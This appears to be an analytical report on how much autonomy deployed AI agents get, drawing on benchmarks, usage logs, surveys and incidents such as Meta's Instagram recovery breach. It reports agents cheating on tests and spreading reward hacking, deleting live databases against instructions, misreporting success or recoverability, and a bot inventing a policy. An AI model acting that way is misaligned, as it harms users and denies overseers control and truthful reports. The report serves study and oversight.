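Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes results for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

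| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok appear in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

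The best models rarely cheat on this test, so giving an agent a goal doesn't inevitably make it cheat. But the worst model in the table cheats nearly 80 times as often as the best. A company that compares support agents by price per resolution may never learn how likely the one it buys is to cheat, especially if the vendor chooses the model.

These rates don't predict how often agents cheat at work, where the temptations may be rarer or harder to notice. Monitors can also miss cheating, so the UK's AI Security Institute, which uses an AI monitor to search for it in its own tests, treats its counts as minimum estimates, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

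Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

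Vaid's results suggest that β, the spread of errors in the earlier review formula, could be large when agents can read one another's work, though they don't give a value for it. Catching cheats late may not stop the spread, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. A company whose support agents share notes on solved cases would do well to review those notes before other agents can copy them.

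### Do limits reduce an agent's output?

Companies might hesitate to limit an agent because they expect it to finish less work. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested this with an agent in business software for managing clients, tasks and invoices. The constrained version could see only the actions its user had permission to take. It checked for missing information before acting, asked which record the user meant if several matched, and waited for approval before starting sensitive multi-step jobs. The unconstrained version had no permission filter, checks before acting or wait for approval, but the software's own security stayed in place.

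| | Constrained agent | Unconstrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed a person after the first request | 8 | 0 |
| Average time for a routine action | 6.0 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

Both unsafe changes affected the wrong client's records. In one case, a user asked the agent to update John's phone number when the system had three clients called John. The unconstrained agent picked the wrong one and reported success. The software's security couldn't prevent this, because the user was allowed to edit all three records and the request was otherwise valid. The constrained agent listed the three clients and asked which one the user meant.

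The limits also helped the constrained agent finish more work. When a user asked for a new client record without giving an email address or phone number, the constrained agent learned what was missing and asked for it. The unconstrained agent got a general error message and guessed until something worked. Both completed the task, but the unconstrained agent took three rounds instead of one. Five of the six extra tasks the constrained agent completed involved unclear names or several steps.

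This result suggests that safety doesn't have to reduce output, but the test was very small. Sohail and Haider ran each of the 25 scenarios once per version, used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, and tested a system of their own. Many of the scenarios were designed to provoke the failures that the limits prevent. Chance could easily produce two unsafe changes in one group and none in the other. Even with no unsafe changes in 25 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. Some limits don't depend on such estimates, because code that hides a forbidden action works whatever the model does. But the check for unclear names depended partly on the model, and it worked in only three of four cases.

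The unconstrained version was also a flawed comparison. All its multi-step jobs failed because it sent actions too quickly once nobody had to approve them. A developer who wanted an agent to work without approval would probably fix that. A company could also get some of the benefit without human approval by giving the agent clear error messages.

The cost comparison depends on what the company counts. Suppose each question or approval costs $1 of an employee's time, and having an employee finish a failed task costs $8. The constrained agent would cost $24, with $8 for its eight interruptions and $16 for its two failures. The unconstrained agent would cost $64 for its eight failures, before any damage from the wrong records. But a company that counts only tasks completed without human help would count 17 for the unconstrained agent and between 15 and 17 for the constrained one, and might switch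 off the limits to save a second and a half per action.

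## Usage data: how much autonomy deployed agents are given

Experiments can test what an agent does with its limits switched off, but finding out how often people switch them off requires records of real use. Most of the public records concern coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. The main source is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which sells one of these agents, Claude Code.

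### What Anthropic's logs show

The study used records from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow a task from start to finish, and from agents that other companies had built on its models, where it could see only individual actions, such as reading a file or sending a message. Anthropic sampled 998,481 of these individual actions. To protect privacy, it had its AI model Claude classify the records instead of having people read them.

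At the time of the study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.) Anthropic thinks experienced users approve fewer individual actions because they watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong.

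The figures don't show that individual users changed their habits, though they may have. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

Interrupting an agent is also a different kind of check from approving its actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reasons from a survey of 203 developers. About 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was taking the wrong approach, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An interruption may also come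 too late, since a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it.

In the records from other companies' agents, about 80% of actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

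These figures are of little use for judging customer support, because software engineering made up nearly half of the actions and customer service no more than a few per cent. A support agent may email customers all day, which Anthropic gives as an example of an irreversible action.

Anthropic later let Stanford researchers run their own study of its usage data. They found that over half of Claude conversations involved handing over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The two results don't conflict, because the Stanford researchers counted conversations instead of single actions and used a broader test. But the difference shows how much the apparent risk depends on what researchers count.

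### The case that agents get too little autonomy

Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is the length of the longest turns in Claude Code. The top 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. These longest turns lengthened smoothly, rather than jumping with each new release as would be expected if people were already using each model's full ability. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

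Anthropic also cites a test by METR, an independent evaluator, in which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn, because an agent may finish a five-hour job much faster than a person. Somebody also needs to check the work of an agent that fails half the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, since it can sell more of its product if customers let agents do more.

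Better support comes from outside the company. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described agents in live use or pilots. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Many respondents kept people involved despite an incentive to remove them, since about 72% of those with deployed agents had built them partly to reduce hours of human work.

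The teams said they limited their agents on purpose, mainly because they couldn't yet make them reliable enough. Agents that served outside customers had especially tight limits, such as fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events about agents, and technology companies including Amazon, Google and IBM helped fund the work. The data are at least a year old, and models have improved a lot since.

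A small number of steps doesn't always mean close supervision. A support agent can look up an order, read the refund policy and pay the refund in three steps. The paper also describes the measure as steps before "user intervention", and a support agent's user is usually the customer. If a customer's reply counts as an intervention, the agent could stay under five steps all day without any employee watching it.

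Security teams also report caution. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), 84% of 100 security leaders agreed that AI agents should do first-line security work, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. Apono, a security company, surveyed 250 senior security professionals and found that most were slowing down their agent projects (Mitchell, 2026, *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*). Respondents in both surveys answer for security failures, so they have more reason to be careful than a support manager with a cost target.

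### When approval stops being a check

After enough routine requests, people start approving them without reading, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They are much more selective about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents.

Most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, who weren't told what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

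In a hypothetical example, customer support employees review 10,000 refunds a month, and 100 of them are mistakes that would cost the company $200 each. A quick glance costs 25 cents and catches 5% of the mistakes, like the testers late in a session. A careful check costs $1 and catches 80%. Neither method rejects any correct refunds.

| | No review | Quick glance | Careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
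| Cost of review | $0 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Mistakes caught | 0 | 5 | 80 |
| Loss from the other mistakes | $20,000 | $19,000 | $4,000 |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $21,500 | $14,000 |
| Refunds approved | 100% | 99.95% | 99.2% |

If employees only glance at refunds, the company saves $1,500 a month by ending their review, and its losses hardly change. A manager could easily conclude that human review wastes money, although careful review would save $6,000 compared with none. The manager couldn't tell the difference from the approval rate, which is above 99% whether employees glance at refunds or review them carefully.

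Anthropic used its results to support a change it made in August 2026. On most plans, new Claude Code sessions now start in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. Combining it with the testers' own judgement would have stopped only six more of the 1,053.

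Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is strong evidence that people are bad at approving long streams of commands, but weaker evidence of how much safer auto mode is in everyday use. The testers had no work of their own at stake, the users in the real sessions weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also replaced the human approver with another check, so a support company can't use these results to justify removing its approvers and putting nothing in their place.

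### Surveys of what agents can access

An agent's authority depends on its permissions as well as on approval, but there is less good data on permissions. Much of it comes from surveys by security companies. For one commissioned by Cequence Security, the research firm EMA questioned 202 technology and security leaders. As Mascellino reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026), 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access required for the job.

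*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes another survey, of 1,100 people who make decisions about IT and security. In it, 70% reported letting AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Giving agents more autonomy could be sensible if they had improved enough, but a company that can't see what its agents did has little basis for judging whether they have.

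Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, found that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permissions review, as Poireault reported in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (2026).

Data taken directly from companies' systems are rarer. Tenable, another security vendor, found that 18% of organisations had overly powerful roles in their Amazon cloud accounts that Amazon's AI services could take on. This measure is much narrower than the survey questions, so the lower figure doesn't prove that respondents were exaggerating. But the sponsors' interests are a reason for caution. Companies that sell access controls tend to report that agents have too much access, while Strike48, which sells AI agents to security teams, reported that customers trust agents too little.

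### Earned trust or drift

People may give agents more autonomy because the agents have proved reliable, or because checking is tedious and they have deadlines. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both. They interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 32% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably, and 34% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they wouldn't read any of the agent's work. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want.

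The same people still kept some firm limits. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never let it run commands with full control of the computer. Most also said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) somewhat supports the idea of earned trust. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. Handing over more work can therefore reflect skill at directing the agent, although the study doesn't show that experts checked the agent's actions.

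The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues fit the drift explanation better. About 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who reviewed the agent's code carefully. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to scrutinise the agents' requests less, and they didn't add more safeguards to compensate. Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

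Wu and colleagues also found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while the type of work explained only 2%. If people were matching autonomy to risk, the type of work would probably matter more. But categories such as "testing" and "planning" are a crude measure of risk, and neither factor explained the remaining 70% or so of the variation.

Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so they don't show how common drift is among companies. But together they suggest that people refuse the permissions that sound most dangerous and gradually stop examining the rest. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, described a similar pattern to Zorz, saying that companies put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

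### Data that could separate the two

If users give agents more autonomy because the agents have earned their trust, they would give an agent more freedom on tasks where it makes few errors and less after a serious error. If users are instead drifting into giving more autonomy, they would approve requests faster near deadlines and after many requests in a row, regardless of the agent's record. Anthropic could test this by checking in its logs whether users return to manual approval after Claude Code does something harmful.

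Error rates by permission level would help too. The closest available data come from a survey of 205 security leaders and technical staff by Teleport (2026), which sells access controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, 76% of organisations that gave AI systems too much access had had an incident, compared with 17% of those that kept access to a minimum. This doesn't show that the extra access caused the incidents. An organisation with many agents has more chances for something to go wrong, and one that has just had an incident is more likely to decide that its agents had too much access.

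Counts of accidents have a similar weakness, because they can't show whether a setting adds risk without a matching count of safe use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and 80 of them, or 28%, involved automatic approval. Claude Code users auto-approve between 20% and 40% of sessions, so 28% is roughly what one would expect if the setting made no difference. This comparison is only rough because the two figures come from different sources.

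A company could better measure how autonomy affects errors by randomly assigning similar cases to different levels of permission and approval, then checking a sample from each level for errors. Without random assignment, wide permissions could look safer than they are if companies give them to their most reliable agents, or more dangerous if companies give them to agents with the hardest work.

### From programmers to support customers

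Programmers who approve a bad command often suffer for it themselves, perhaps by losing an afternoon's work or having to explain the damage to colleagues. They can also test the agent's code before using it, and can often restore an earlier version. If programmers still stop reading requests, a support employee who approves refunds for strangers probably has even less reason to keep reading them. The customer who loses the money has no access to the settings and can't interrupt the agent.

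Support companies may also be less likely to notice the errors. In the EMA survey that Mascellino reported, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, but an agent that wrongly refuses a refund is acting within its scope, so it would not set off an alarm for unauthorised actions. The company could still test its approvers as Anthropic tested programmers, by adding a few wrong decisions to the queue and counting how many they catch.

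## Incident reports: what failed and what companies withdrew

A company that doesn't test its checks may learn that one is missing only after somebody exploits the gap. This happened to Meta in spring 2026. For about six weeks, an AI-assisted support tool let strangers take over accounts on Instagram, which Meta owns. The case is unusually well documented because Meta reported the breach to state attorneys general and journalists saw some of Meta's internal documents.

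### Meta's support assistant

On 19 March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram that would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). It could report scams, change privacy settings and reset passwords. Password resets are on the top rung of the ladder of permissions.

Meta let the assistant take these actions on Facebook first and promised them on Instagram "in the future". But it had also started offering the assistant, in selected cases in the United States and Canada, to people who couldn't log in to either service. These people need password resets the most, but they are also the hardest to distinguish from people trying to steal an account.

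Meta had a good reason to want such a tool. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security blog Cybersecguru as saying that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of messages to an automated ticketing system. Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) traces the launch to a long-standing lack of human support. Without the assistant, many locked-out users would therefore have faced a long wait or received no help at all.

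### The missing check

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure in High Touch Support, a tool that helped people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. They could ask it to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the email address they gave didn't match the one on file, but it didn't check this properly and sent links to addresses unconnected to the account. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

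The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people as affected. Meta calls its figures an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, from Meta's internal documents, that about 34,000 accounts were affected in some way and that attackers breached 20,000 of them. The other 14,000 may include accounts that two-factor authentication protected.

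Attackers also changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts, about one in six of those they breached. Short usernames sell for high prices, and the attackers valued the ones they took at over half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. They may also have seen other victims' private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth. Meta told Maine that it hadn't offered these victims identity theft protection.

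The breach lasted 44 days, an average of about 460 accounts a day, though the attacks were probably not evenly spread. If the check had worked, no links would have been sent to unregistered addresses, so a daily count of such links would have revealed the problem almost immediately. Meta hasn't said whether anyone kept one. The usual support metrics would not have helped, because each theft would have been counted as a "contained" contact, meaning one handled without a human agent.

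Meta found the flaw the same day that instructions for exploiting it began to spread on the messaging service Telegram. That weekend, strangers posted political messages from the Obama White House's dormant account and from the account of a senior Space Force official. Meta confirms that somebody hacked the Obama account but disputes that they used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

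### Was the AI at fault?

Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blames a bug in a separate code path. The missing check was ordinary software, and a web form with no AI would have sent the same links if it had relied on the same broken comparison. Meta's explanation also fits how little the attackers had to manipulate the tool. Some of the experts Reuters interviewed described the attack as prompt injection, which means manipulating an AI system with carefully worded text. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, thinks it barely qualifies because the attackers simply asked for access.

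Willison, a software developer, concludes instead that no company should let a support bot complete an account takeover in one step. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift similarly told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". On this view, it matters little which piece of software contained the bug, because Meta should not have let one missing comparison give a stranger control of an account.

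The critics have the stronger argument on permissions, and Meta's own letter supports them. By Meta's account, the tool was never supposed to send a link to an unregistered address, so it didn't need the ability to do so. Meta could have built a tool that sent links only to the address on file, with no way to enter another. Honest users would have received the same service in the same few seconds, and the broken comparison would have done no harm.

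Meta gained nothing from this extra power, because it meant to reject the requests that the power made possible. As with the unnecessary access reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, haste or carelessness is a better explanation than a calculated risk. A company in a hurry to automate may be more careless, but that is different from weighing the savings against the thefts.

### Would employees have done better?

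Meta's history with human support gives some reason to doubt The Next Web's argument that a human support agent would have verified the person's identity first. TechYes' *Meta allegedly fired contractors employees oops account recovery abuse* (2022) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation of Oops, an internal recovery channel that handled about 50,000 tasks in 2020. One employee whom Meta fired said that hackers had tricked him into filing fraudulent requests. Another denied an allegation of receiving thousands of dollars in Bitcoin for helping hackers. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that people can trick human support staff as well as bots.

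Nobody has published the error rate of either system, so we can't say which was safer per request, but they fail in different ways. A thief who used Oops had to find an employee to deceive or bribe, who could help with only so many accounts before somebody noticed. The support tool was always available, and once its check was missing, the same request worked repeatedly. A company can accept a small chance of failure in each of many separate human decisions and still limit its total losses. A single automated check that applies to every request needs much more testing, because its failure affects everyone.

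A human approver might not have solved the problem. An employee who saw only a username and an email address would have had nothing to compare them with, and the coding testers described earlier approved most dangerous commands even when they could read them. A simple software limit would have been cheaper and more reliable.

### What is known about Meta's motives

No public document shows that a cost or containment target led Meta to set this permission. But there is plenty of evidence that Meta was trying to automate work quickly. According to TechSpot's summary of a Reuters investigation, Meta considered cutting some teams by as much as 60% and relying more on AI agents under a restructuring plan called Project OT. Meta cut 10% of its workforce in May 2026, shortly before it discovered the breach. In April, an internal post had warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale,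 disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

According to other internal posts, major technical and security incidents had risen 40% in a year. But changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220%, so incidents per code change may have fallen by more than half. The number of new or improved features that reached users rose only 36%, so incidents per feature stayed about the same. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures. They mostly concern engineering and don't explain why a support tool could send a link to an unregistered address.

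Meta also reported benefits. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, published in December 2025, states that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide over the previous year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. The rise in the success rate was relative, like an increase from 40% to 52%, and Meta didn't publish the actual rates.

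After the breach, Meta again cited the improvement in recoveries and credited its new AI agents, according to Isaac and Tan. In the December post, published more than three months before the assistant's general launch, Meta had credited a wider set of changes, including better recognition of users' devices and an optional selfie video to prove identity. The figures suggest that Meta's efforts had helped many users regain their accounts, but they don't measure the effect of the tool that failed.

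Reuters reported that news of the breach unsettled investors already worried about AI spending, and that Meta's shares fell more than 5%. For a company of Meta's size, that is tens of billions of dollars in market value, or more than $1 million for each hijacked account. If the breach caused even a small part of the fall, Meta's shareholders may have lost more than its users did.

The fall in Meta's share price counts against the claim that companies bear too little of the harm from their agents. But the fall came only after the attackers had defaced famous accounts, which gives the claim some support. Six weeks of thefts from less prominent people had no visible effect on the shares. A manager deciding how carefully to test a recovery tool can't assume that its failure will make the news.

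### The shutdown

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem. It also cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent and made owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again. On Monday 1 June, a spokesperson said Meta had fixed the issue. More users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, and attackers on Telegram said the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Some of those users may have only then noticed an earlier theft, so their reports don't prove the fix failed.

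In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, some victims said they had no way to escalate the problem to a person. But Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that she got her account back in 5 to 10 minutes.

Meta quickly withdrew one way of using AI to recover an account, while its support assistant kept working elsewhere. The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw record a decision to leave all products on and pause one experiment, which Meta called "IG Forgot Password Chat". This experiment was probably the tool that Meta described to the attorneys general, though the two sets of documents use different names.

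Meta told the attorneys general that it would repair the check before relaunching the tool. By early December 2026, more than six months after the shutdown, it doesn't appear to have announced a relaunch. Meta's product page *Customer support*, still online in September, offered password resets on Facebook and described the same feature as "coming soon to Instagram". In December, Meta's *Account recovery & support* was still advertising an assistant that could resolve problems from start to finish. Companies don't always update such pages promptly, and Meta could have restored the tool without announcing it.

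Meta kept using AI for support after the breach. In August it made an AI assistant the main way for outside developers to get help with its software, according to *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option* (Hutchinson, 2026). The assistant answers questions using technical documents and information about the developer's own app. From what Meta has described, it sits on the lower rungs of the ladder, where a mistake might waste a developer's time but wouldn't give the wrong person access to an account.

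### Four smaller incidents

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching computers logged them out. One emailed the company's support address, and "Sam" replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot. Other users read about the supposed rule online, and some announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised publicly, said the user had received a refund, and promised to label AI replies in support emails. Sam could only answer questions, so the case shows that a company can lose customers even when it gives an AI the lowest level of autonomy.

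Replit's coding agent did more direct damage in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days, the company began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones. It also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes but not make them.

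A similar deletion in April 2026 took nine seconds. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had given a routine task to Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the storage that held the company's database, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, and its clients temporarily lost access to bookings and customer records. The company recovered the data two days later.

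This account comes mainly from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who had good reason to stress the agent's failings over his own company's. He published what he called the agent's "written confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. It does suggest that the agent had instructions not to take destructive actions without permission, and that nothing in the software enforced them.

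The role of AI in an outage at Amazon is more disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 by deciding to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically that an engineer had broader access permissions than intended. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its regions in mainland China, and that no customer had contacted it about it.

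Both accounts could be accurate. A role with broader access than intended gives any agent that uses it too much permission. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but the company still needed a check suited to an agent that could act on a bad decision at once. It later required engineers to get a colleague's review before using access to live systems. The Financial Times also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools every week, though that target was for using the tools, not for letting them work without approval.

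### What the agents could do

| Incident | Permission involved | Missing check | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's support bot, April 2025 | Answer customers' emails | A comparison of the answer with company policy | Customers who believed the false rule, and Cursor |
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Change a live database | An enforced barrier between development and live data | The customer building the application |
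| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 (disputed) | Delete a live environment with an engineer's access | A second engineer's review | Users of one service in one region |
| Cursor's coding agent at PocketOS, April 2026 | Delete the storage holding a live database | A lock that enforced the written rule | PocketOS, car rental companies and probably their customers |
| Meta's recovery tool, April–May 2026 | Send password reset links | A working comparison with the email address on file | Up to 20,225 Instagram users |

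### What the companies withdrew

| Incident | Documented commercial motive | What the company withdrew | How fast | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's support bot | Used AI to answer support emails first; no published cost target | Nothing; it added labels to AI replies | Corrected the false rule publicly within hours | The bot stayed in use |
| Replit's agent | None for this permission | Direct access to live data during development | Began within days | Intended as a lasting change |
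| Amazon's Kiro | A reported target for weekly use of AI tools | Access to live systems without peer review | No date published | No end announced |
| Cursor's coding agent at PocketOS | None for this permission | Nothing reported | Not known | Not known |
| Meta's recovery tool | Faster support at all hours; no published cost target | The whole tool | The day Meta found the flaw, 44 days after the breach began | No relaunch announced by early December 2026 |

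Only Meta is known to have withdrawn a whole tool. Replit and Amazon kept their agents and put limits around them, and Cursor kept its bot and labelled it. These responses were milder than those of Klarna and Australia's Commonwealth Bank, which returned work to people without any single incident of this kind. The milder response may also be the right one when a software barrier can fix the fault. Removing the agents altogether would have deprived customers of whatever good they were doing.

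Companies varied more in how quickly they noticed the harm than in how quickly they reacted to it. Lemkin and Crane could see that their own data had disappeared. At Meta, users bore the losses, and the company took 44 days to discover the breach. This difference fits the idea that companies are slower to find harm that other people bear. But a missing database is also much easier to notice than a stolen account among billions, so the difference might have been just as large if Meta had been liable for every theft.

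### Why reported incidents are a biased sample

These cases became public because the failures were dramatic, embarrassing or both. Lemkin and Crane described their losses online to people who already followed the industry, and the Instagram attackers chose some accounts because they were famous. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund. That error, the best-known chatbot error in air travel, became public because the passenger took the airline to a tribunal, which few people would do over a small sum.

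Incident databases that draw on the news have the same bias. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in one such database, covers an earlier case in which an agent exposed sensitive data at Meta. It cites what "the article" reported to justify calling the event an incident. Without that article, the event might not have entered the database.

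Selective press coverage could make rare failures look common. Suppose support agents make 1,000 serious mistakes in a month. Ten of them delete data or give away accounts, and 990 wrongly refuse refunds. If the press reports half of the deletions and account takeovers but only one in 1,000 of the wrongful refusals, readers will see about five of the former and one of the latter. They would conclude that five in six mistakes involve deleted data or stolen accounts, when the true share is one in 100.

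The law makes some failures more visible than others. Meta had to tell attorneys general about the hijacked accounts because the accounts contained personal data. A company that wrongly refuses 20,000 refunds usually has no similar duty to count the refusals and publish the number. Dukes and Zhu's model of customer service predicts that a company may profit from such refusals, so the incidents that would best test the model are among the least likely to be reported.

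Selective reporting can also make agents look worse than they are, because a locked-out user who quickly gets back into an account rarely makes the news. Meta's tool may have helped many such users during the same 44 days, but Meta hasn't published the number, so the 20,225 hijacked accounts could be a large or small share of the tool's resets.

The record of withdrawals is also incomplete. Public failures push companies to announce shutdowns, but after a near miss a company can narrow an agent's permissions, and later restore them, without telling anyone. The five incidents therefore can't show how often companies roll back their agents or how long the changes last. Even in Meta's case, where the exact date of the shutdown is on record, outsiders don't know whether the tool is back.

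## Reversals without a single incident, and surveys of rollbacks

The Swedish payments company Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both used AI to reduce their need for human support staff, and both partly reversed this in 2025. Klarna's service had got worse, and the bank's staff were struggling with more calls than it had planned for. Neither company was responding to a breach or a deleted database.

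### Klarna

In 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees and had cut the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to two. The company had already shed hundreds of jobs and expected to shed more, according to the Irish Examiner's *Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs*.

Those figures don't show that the assistant solved hard problems. If a bot answers many simple questions in seconds, the average resolution time falls even if difficult problems take as long as before. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant that year, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and soon passed him to a person, and he described it as basically a filter in front of customer support.

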